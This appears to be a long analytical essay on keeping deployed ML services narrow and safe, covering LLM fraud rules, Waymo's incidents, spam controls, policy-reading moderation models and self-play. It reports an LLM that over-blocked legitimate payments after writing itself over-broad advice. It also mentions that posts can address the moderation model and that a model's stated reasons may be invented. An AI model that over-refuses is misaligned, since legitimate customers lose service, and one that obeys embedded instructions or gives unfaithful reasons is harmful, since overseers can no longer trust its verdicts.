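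Tan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, a language model reviewed past mistakes each week and wrote itself plain-text advice to read when judging new payments. With GPT-5.4, the share of payments blocked rose from 8.6% to 41.4%, though only 5% of the payments in the sample were fraudulent. Two other language models also blocked far more than before. The models drew lessons that were too broad, and no other part of the system checked those lessons. Nothing suggests that the models had aims of their own.

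In the second arrangement, the language model could only suggest the ingredients of precise rules. An ordinary program combined these into rules, tested them on payments with known outcomes, and accepted a limited number per week. The accepted rules could change only borderline decisions and stayed fixed until the next weekly update. With GPT-5.4, this version blocked 6.4% of payments and caught more fraud than the same model without the rules. Its safety depends on keeping the program that tests and accepts rules out of the language model's control.

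## Can a service be kept narrow by restricting its inputs?

Instead of retraining a deployed model to suit its inputs, a developer can keep the model fixed and control which inputs reach it, so that it never receives most of the inputs for which it has no stored response. In the toy model of search, this means reducing *N*, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. Self-driving car companies choose where and when their cars drive. Mail services and banks limit who may use the service and how much.

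### The parts of an operational design domain

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International (2021), defines the terms of automated driving. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include places, types of road, weather, time of day and traffic. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, using only certain roads.

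Guidance from the University of York says that after stating the limits, developers must show that the car drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who can't show this may have to tighten the limits.

Detecting when a car has left its domain takes some judgement, because rain can start in minutes and dirt can hide lane markings. SAE International doesn't count every such change as leaving the domain. In one of its examples, a car that needs visible lane lines crosses a short faded stretch using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

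A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, so it must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to its depot. It can also request remote assistance, where a person elsewhere gives information or advice but the car still does the driving. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant might see through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell it to continue. The employee who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was providing this kind of help.

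### What do the limits remove?

Maps remove much of the need to interpret the permanent features of a road. Waymo describes its maps as a memory that lets the car's computer concentrate on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Limiting where and in what weather the cars drive removes whole groups of events. A fleet that drives only in Phoenix hardly needs a response to black ice. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) said that the company's cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working towards driving in snowier weather.

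Restricting a service's inputs can reduce danger much faster than fixing problems as they appear. On the imaginary road with 10,000 kinds of surprise, it would take almost 700 million miles to halve the rate of surprises by fixing each kind as it appeared, while a restriction that excluded half of the kinds would halve the rate on the first day.

But some limits replace one set of cases with another. Jacobs notes in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that freeways have no pedestrians or complex intersections, but that cars there must handle higher speeds, merging traffic and abrupt braking.

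Limiting a self-driving service to certain places and weather cannot control what people do there. A child can run into the road on a sunny day in a perfectly mapped suburb, and a crew can start roadworks without telling anyone. A large fleet will also encounter the remaining rare events often. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At a rate of one serious mistake per million passes, they would make one about every 100 days.

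The San Antonio flood shows both the speed and the weakness of this approach. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek (Ferrell 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The same day, Waymo changed its weather controls and maps to keep its cars away from more roads and conditions with a high risk of flooding. It could do this at once because it owned all 3,791 vehicles covered by the recall, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

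A month later Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. By then some of its cars in Atlanta had run into floodwater too, and it paused service there. Keeping cars out of floods requires predicting where the water will be, and flash floods are hard to predict.

### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 tested the last part of the system, the fallback. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) put the number of customers affected at 130,000.

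Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed, and waited at the junction until someone answered.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

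Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that not all of these were at dark signals, since the total includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually, which matches the remaining 4%. (It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars.)

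According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

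Remote help failed because so many cars needed it at once. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently. On average eight need it at any moment, and a team of 20 assistants would be too small less than 0.01% of the time. But in a blackout the requests aren't independent. If 300 cars need help at once and each takes a minute, the same team needs 15 minutes to help them all. Robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that assistants might have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

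The episode also shows that a safe stop can endanger people elsewhere. A car stopped at a junction is less likely to hit anything, which is the purpose of a minimal risk condition in J3016, but it can still make the city less safe if it blocks an ambulance.

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars. It now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need confirmation less often. Fresh information lets the system use a response it already has, as the count of recent declines does with a stolen card. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a Waymo employee who admitted that the company "did not perform well" and said that it now keeps a line of communication open for large events.

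These changes should help in the next power cut, but it is less clear that they would help in a different emergency. In a news story republished by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake, which might also disrupt the networks that carry requests for help. Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests it could handle.

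### Can a service tell when an input is unfamiliar?

A satellite signal can show that a car has left the area its map covers, but no sensor measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Developers have to detect unfamiliar inputs without knowing what they will be.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a classifier gives no category a high score. But a classifier can give a very high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a message to Graham's filter contains three words that each have a spam probability of 0.01, and the rest is in a language absent from the filter's training data. The three words give log-odds of −13.8, or about a one in a million chance of spam. The unknown words lower that estimate further, because the filter assigns each a spam probability slightly below one half.

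Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is, and flag the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that this can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on. The house numbers were simpler images, so they were easier to predict even though none were in the training data.

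Detectors are easier to evade when an opponent knows about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. A spammer who knows the detector can look for a message that fools both the detector and the filter.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of these but flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of a million inputs, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If every alarm stops a car or goes to a remote assistant, a more cautious detector will put more strain on the fallback, the part that failed in San Francisco.

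Detection also helps only if the car responds correctly. In San Antonio, the car noticed the water but responded wrongly. The construction-zone failures, by contrast, were at least partly failures to recognize a limit, since the cars drove past road-closure signs. Waymo had found at least 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones by its June recall, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026).

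### Restricting people who want to get in

Spammers and fraudsters, unlike floods, look for gaps in a company's limits. Restrictions work against them mainly by making access more expensive or less profitable.

Email services use three standards to check where a message came from. With SPF, the owner of an internet domain such as example.com publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving service checks using a key published by the domain's owner. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain shown in the "From" line. It also lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

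Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. That figure doesn't measure the drop in spam, because part of the decline probably came from legitimate senders who started authenticating their mail.

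A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three authentication checks, or send from a hijacked account. Authentication establishes who is responsible for a message, which makes sender reputation more useful, but it doesn't limit what the sender writes. The complaint limit does so indirectly, since a sender of 10,000 messages breaks it with 30 complaints. But users have to see the spam before they can complain, and the spammer can then switch to a new domain that has no complaints against it.

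Google also verifies advertisers' identities and shows users who is behind an ad. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* doesn't compare fraud with and without these checks, but it shows that much enforcement is still needed. In 2025 Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, including 4 million for activity related to scams. It stopped over 99% of those ads before anyone saw them. It caught the rest, up to about 83 million, later, and may have missed others entirely. The report doesn't include the number of suspended accounts that had passed verification, so we can't tell whether the checks failed or most offenders never completed them.

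Transaction limits work differently, because they reduce what an opponent gains from each success. Suppose a fraudster pays $100 for a stolen identity good enough to open an account, and has a 50% chance of getting one payment past the bank's model. If the payment can be $1,000, the fraudster makes an average of $400 per account. If the bank limits new accounts to $150, the fraudster loses an average of $25. The limit makes the fraud unprofitable even though the bank's model is no better at recognizing the fraudster's tricks. Identity checks strengthen the limit, since without them the fraudster could open hundreds of accounts for almost nothing.

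The limit has to stay low enough to make fraud unprofitable, which also stops honest new customers from making larger payments. If the price of a stolen identity falls to $50, the same limit leaves the fraudster with a profit of $25 per account. The limit also doesn't restrict the content of a payment request, so a verified business can still send a false invoice for $149.

These restrictions can reduce the number of attacks a model faces and the damage each one does. But they can't give it a fixed list of what permitted users might say or do, so the hardest part of filtering mail remains.

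### Will companies keep the domain small?

An owner who restricts a service loses business. WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported that Waymo, which had recently raised $16 billion, expanded to ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 and aimed to grow from over 400,000 paid trips a week to more than a million by the end of the year. By May it had reached 500,000, and Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) described access to freeways and airports as important for its expansion.

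Waymo's expansion continued in September, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa and reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver has snow every winter, and a year earlier Waymo was still working towards driving in snow. In October, six months after the flood in San Antonio, the company opened its service there to everyone, including trips to the airport (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

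Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025, paused them in May 2026 because of construction zones, resumed them in the summer and stopped again in November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). The two pauses are evidence that a company under strong commercial pressure will sometimes stop serving some roads for safety. But Waymo had resumed freeway rides before its fix for construction zones worked well enough.

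In its January filing, Waymo opposed a proposal that would require a new 30-day attestation whenever a company changes its domain in a way that affects its passenger safety plan. Waymo argued that the rule was meant to give newcomers experience on California's roads, which established operators already have. That argument is reasonable for a few extra streets but less convincing for a new type of road, where the company's experience may not carry over, as the construction zones showed.

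Keeping a driverless car service small can also mean more crashes, if its cars are safer than the drivers they replace. By Waymo's figures for city streets, each million miles driven by its cars instead of people would prevent about three injury crashes. This is a strong reason to expand into similar cities, but a much weaker reason to expand onto freeways, which those figures leave out, or into snow. Waymo also learns from the rare events its cars encounter, so a fleet that never left Phoenix would be slow to prepare for anywhere else.

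Expansion is a problem for the argument from stored heuristics, even when it saves lives. Each new city, road type and season adds cases that need different responses, which gives Waymo more incentive to rely on reasoning at run time. A company could avoid much of this by running a small fleet on a few dry, well-mapped streets, but it would not provide a million trips a week.

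## Why are platforms giving content moderation to models that read the policy?

A social network can verify its users' identities and limit how often they post, but it can't list everything they might say. Content moderation, which means finding posts, videos and advertisements that break a platform's rules, has to deal with a long tail of unusual cases and with people who disguise banned material. Platforms also keep revising what they allow, a source of change that spam filters and driverless taxis mostly don't face.

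### One classifier for each kind of violation

The older design uses fixed classifiers, each trained to recognize one kind of violation or a set list of them. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) announced a free service of this type that checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. People label thousands of training examples for it according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the labelled violations have in common.

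Classifiers trained on labelled examples work badly on new kinds of content. If a dangerous stunt becomes popular among teenagers, the classifier has not been trained on any examples of it. By the time people have collected and labelled enough videos, the craze may be over, just as a short fraud attack can end before a bank releases its next model.

The other problem is policy changes, which are real drift by the formal definition because they change the right answer for the same post. The platform knows exactly when the change happens and what changed, which isn't true of most drift, but it can't update the classifier until people have relabelled the old examples. Google updated its advertising and publisher policies 35 times in 2025, about once every ten days. If new labels took a month to gather, there would be about three more updates in that time.

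Policies are also long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Many of those words describe exceptions that rarely apply, so even a large set of labelled posts may contain few examples of them.

### Putting the policy in the input

A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the written policy along with each item. It works like this:

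1. Staff write a policy that defines its terms, describes what is banned and what is allowed, and gives a few examples close to the boundary.
2. Software puts the policy and one post into the model's input.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the rules apply to the post.
4. It outputs a verdict, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for an allowed post, and can add the number of the rule.
5. The platform's other software removes the post, shows it to fewer people, sends it to a human moderator or leaves it alone.

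The model's weights stay fixed. They store a general ability to apply written rules, and the platform supplies its own rules at run time. This is like the networks that learned new tasks with frozen weights, except that the model gets a description of the task and may need no examples.

Suppose a video-game forum bans "instructions for cheating and links to cheating software", but allows other discussion of cheating. Its moderators notice that sellers of a cheating program called AimPro advertise it without a link, by saying it still works. They add a line to the policy that bans "statements that a particular cheating program currently avoids detection". The table shows the verdicts a careful reader would reach.

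| Post | Original policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Download AimPro 4 from the link below." | Violation | Violation |
| "AimPro 4 still works after today's patch." | Allowed | Violation |
| "AimPro 4 still works after today's patch. Developers, please fix this!" | Allowed | Violation |
| "I'm tired of losing to cheats." | Allowed | Allowed |

The edit takes effect with the next post, whereas a fixed classifier would need newly labelled posts and retraining. The third post shows a mistake in the edit, because the moderators didn't mean to ban complaints. They can correct this with one more sentence, but they have to notice it first. An edit to the policy is in effect a new release of the service, so it needs testing even though the weights haven't changed.

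### From GPT-4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a way to do this testing. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without being given the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels. Some disagreements are model mistakes, but others come from ambiguities in the policy, which the experts then rewrite. OpenAI claimed that this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the company found that GPT-4 did better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones.

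In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI made it by further training its general gpt-oss models to apply policies, and it comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. OpenAI had already built a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, for its own products, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching human experts' judgements.

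OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model applied several policies to a text at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about all of them. The other two used public datasets, one of texts that OpenAI had labelled in 2022 and one, called ToxicChat, of messages to a chatbot. For these two, the table gives the F1 score, which was also used in the fraud tests.

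| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 collection (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% score counts a text as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so its accuracy on individual policies is higher. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, that accuracy would be about 86%. But a platform that relied on the whole set of verdicts would still have at least one wrong for more than half of these texts. The further training added 14 points when the model applied several policies at once, but only about 2.5 points on the two public collections.

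OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy-reading model is most useful where such labels don't exist because the harm is new or the policy has just changed. This fits the argument that stored heuristics work better when inputs are steady.

### Which posts reach the slow model?

Reasoning about every post takes time and computing power, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they pick out. The company sets these classifiers to catch nearly everything relevant, which produces many false alarms. In some launches, it still used up to 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning.

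Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 27,000 break its rules. A fast classifier passes 95% of the violations and 5% of the harmless posts to the slow model. The slow model then has to read about 74,000 posts instead of a million, and the classifier misses only 1,350 violations.

This arrangement brings back part of the problem the slow model was meant to solve. If the fast classifier recognizes only 20% of a new kind of violation, the system can catch at most 20% of it, however well the slow model applies the policy. The platform could reduce this weakness by also sending the slow model anything users report and a random sample of everything else. Stripe lets a sample of suspicious payments through for a similar reason.

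The slow model also doesn't have to delay every post. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the model detects something unsafe. This is reasonable for a rude comment, but less reasonable for content that causes harm the first time someone sees it.

The cost of doing without a first stage depends heavily on the model. Majumdar and colleagues tested Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, and it processed about 49 posts with images per minute. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 2,600 a minute, so around 53 copies running at that speed could keep up with the whole network. With Google's Gemini 3.5, they paid up to $49 for 4,000 posts. At that price, checking all of Bluesky would cost about $46,000 a day, and Bluesky is small compared with Facebook or TikTok.

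### A comparison on Bluesky

The same study is the best independent test of policy-reading models on real posts. Majumdar and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post using the platform's published categories, and a third settled disagreements. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules. The team then gave several models Bluesky's policy and compared the models' verdicts with the labels Bluesky itself had applied.

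| System | Violations caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50% | 16% | 0.24 |

Gemini's F1 score was nearly three times Bluesky's, but it would be better suited to choosing posts for people to review than to removing them by itself. On a million random posts, a model with Gemini's error rates would correctly flag about 18,000 and wrongly flag nearly 15,000. Bluesky's own system made no false alarms in this sample, but it flagged only a handful of posts, so its true precision could be well below 100%.

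The random sample contained so few violations that two or three posts could change a model's detection rate by ten percentage points. This could explain the differences among the best models, but the gap between Bluesky and the models is too large to explain this way. Researchers, not professional moderators, labelled the posts. Bluesky's system also combines an outside company's classifiers with human moderators, who handle rude posts, intolerance and threats, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading the policy.

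In other parts of the study, the models flagged far too many posts when they received only short definitions of the categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The models were evidently using the text of the policy, at least in deciding which posts not to flag.

Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further to detect a fixed list of harms. With its own list, it scored 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its score to 0.24, but ordinary Llama 4 reached 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one set of rules had made the model worse at following another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found a similar problem with QwenGuard, which scored 84.6 on its own developers' benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on others.

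A small model trained to accept different rules didn't solve the problem. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier with 3 billion weights that takes a rule phrased as a question and outputs a single score. Its developers reported an F1 of 91.3% on their test of adapting to different rules. On the random Bluesky posts, it caught 96% of violations but flagged about a third of all posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. It could still be useful as the fast first stage, where false alarms matter less.

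Platforms can also give the model examples instead of a written policy. With ten typical cases of each violation and ten harmless posts, Gemini scored 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. But the examples included images, which made this 2.7 times as expensive, and platforms would have to find new examples if the policy changed.

### What have Meta and TikTok changed?

Meta announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) argued that AI was well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams and drug sales, where opponents keep changing their tactics. It said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most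 serious decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts.

By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, and the company planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though it said its reason was quality. A policy-reading model is slower and more expensive than a fixed classifier, but cheaper than a human reviewer.

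Meta hasn't explained how its models use the written policy. The Decoder reports that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so some of the rules may be stored in the weights. It also reports that Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Changing the model can change verdicts across the service even if the policy stays the same, so Meta would need to repeat its tests.

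In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. One called the situation "really a mess" (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Those tests are internal, and nobody outside Meta has verified them (Infobae, *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026).

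The outside evidence is also weak. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These are only the cases one organization could document. They don't show that all the decisions were wrong or that an AI system made them, and people may have become more likely to report incidents.

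TikTok has automated even more, apparently without relying on policy-reading models. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) describes systems that scan each video's images, sound, keywords and links for signs of a violation. They remove a video only when their confidence is high, and send ambiguous cases to people, such as a bottle of kombucha that looks like alcohol or a religious symbol that resembles an extremist one.

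In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok's automated systems made 87% of its 175 million removals, according to figures in IT-Online's *TikTok removed more than 1m SA videos in Q4 2025* (2026). In the next quarter, they made 97% of 184 million. TikTok restored 4.8% of removed videos in each quarter. This is mildly reassuring, since a sharp rise in wrong removals would probably have led to more successful appeals. But some users never appeal, and the restoration rate doesn't measure the violations that TikTok missed.

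TikTok has cut its human moderation teams. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* reports that 400 moderators in London lost their jobs in December 2025, and that the company later announced cuts in Ireland and Nashville. Lynda Ouazar, one of the London moderators, compared the AI's decisions with human teams' decisions every week. She said the AI was improving very slowly and still couldn't tell a person cooking with a knife from a person threatening someone with one. Human moderation can also fail. When a man harmed himself on a livestream in August 2026, TikTok said its AI flagged the video within minutes, but the moderator who tried to remove it got an error message.

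### Counting blocked advertisements

Google uses Gemini models to review advertisements and says they judge what the advertiser intends. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* contrasts them with earlier keyword-based systems. The models also use evidence outside the advertisement, such as the account's age and patterns across a campaign. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a common type of text advertisement, as soon as advertisers submitted them.

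Google reports that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google also reports that it wrongly suspended 80% fewer advertisers than the year before.

The higher count doesn't show that Gemini is more accurate. A company blocks more advertisements if its system catches a larger share of the bad ones, but also if scammers submit more of them or if the system blocks honest ones more often. In this invented example, the total rises by 60% even though the system catches a smaller share of the bad advertisements and blocks honest ones more often.

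| Advertisements | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, submitted | 6 million | 10 million |
| Violating, blocked | 4.8 million (80%) | 7.5 million (75%) |
| Honest, blocked | 0.2 million | 0.5 million |
| Total blocked | 5 million | 8 million |
| Violating, shown to users | 1.2 million | 2.5 million |

The total also depends on how a company classifies its decisions. Google restricts some advertisements instead of blocking them, for instance by limiting who can see them. PPC Land reports that the number of restricted advertisements fell from 9.1 billion to 4.8 billion over the same period, and suggests that Google may have moved some kinds of advertisement from the restricted group to the blocked one. The combined number of blocked and restricted advertisements fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion.

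Google's claim to have stopped over 99% of violating advertisements before display has a different weakness, because it leaves out violating advertisements that Google never recognized. A system could miss half of all scams and still score 99% if, of the scams it did catch, it blocked 99% before display.

The fall in wrong suspensions is more informative because it concerns errors. Total suspensions also fell, but only by 36%, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. If wrong suspensions fell by 80%, their share of the total fell by about 69%. Google's report doesn't give the number of wrong suspensions in either year or explain how Google identified them, and a system could reduce them by letting more scammers stay. To measure both kinds of error, Google would have to label a random sample of all the advertisements it receives, as Majumdar and colleagues did with posts.

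### Wording, languages and reasons

A policy-reading model's verdicts can change with the wording and length of the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises writers to avoid vague words such as "usually" and to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) seemed to work best. The model can give reasonable answers with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but Meta's policy would come to roughly 35,000. A platform could split a long policy into parts and apply each separately, though this takes more computation and may separate a rule from its exception.

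Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when they gave it more or less detail. Even a 4% change can matter, because only 2.7% of random posts broke the rules. Human moderators also interpret policies differently. Two of the researchers often disagreed when they independently judged which of two models had made the better decision in disputed cases. But with a model, a platform can test a proposed wording on thousands of old posts before adopting it, which would take human teams much longer. A person can also write a post addressed to the model, since it receives both the policy and the post as text.

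Quality probably also varies by language. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. The test didn't involve applying policies, so the gaps in moderation could be larger or smaller. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That coverage is an advantage where content would otherwise get no review, but it doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

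Meta's average of 13% fewer mistakes could hide an increase in some languages. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of posts are in languages that the models handle well. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes than people on those posts and 50% more on the rest, the total would still fall by 13%. Separate results for each language would show whether this is happening, and platforms could keep human reviewers wherever the models do worse.

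Finally, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that aren't in the policy. The driving models that planned equally good paths without their explanations are evidence that a written explanation can have little effect on a model's output. In the Bluesky study, two models cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict and less similar ones when they disagreed. The citations were therefore somewhat related to the verdicts, but a model could have reached its verdict first and then found a rule to fit it.

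Even so, a cited rule gives moderators something to check, while a fixed classifier would give them only a score. If the model removes the complaint about AimPro and cites the new ban on saying that a cheating program avoids detection, the forum's staff can see that the ban is too broad, even if the citation doesn't reflect how the model reached its verdict.

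## Does competition between learning systems make abilities grow without limit?

When the moderators of the video-game forum ban a phrase, the sellers of AimPro look for another, and the moderators have to edit the policy again. Each side's improvement creates a new task for the other. If both sides were learning systems, this could continue without anyone designing the tasks, and a narrow service might acquire abilities its developers never planned.

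Researchers have built contests like this on purpose, mostly in games. In self-play, a system trains against itself or past versions of itself. In co-evolution, separate populations develop together, and each one is part of the problem the others have to solve.

### How AlphaZero teaches itself

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and no knowledge except the rules. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go better than any human. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, describe the training loop:

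1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, a tree search tries out possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to examine and how good they are.
2. The program stores the games, including the moves that the search preferred.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's preferences and its estimates match the results of the games.
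4. The new network plays the next batch of games.

Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 10% to retreating a knight. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later, so it gives the retreat 80%. Training moves the network towards that figure, storing the search's result as a heuristic, so next time the search starts with the retreat and can look further ahead. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program always faces one of equal strength.

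The resulting ability is superhuman but no broader than before. AlphaZero's training method is general, but each network it produces is specialized. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network AlphaZero trained for chess can't play Go well.

### Boxes, ramps and obstacle courses

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, looked for a wider range of skills in a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI. Each team had one to three players, in a world with three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players could grab objects and lock them so that the other team couldn't move them. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. The hiders gained a point at every step when all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The scoring didn't depend directly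 on boxes or ramps.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers use a ramp to get over the shelter's walls |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
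| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

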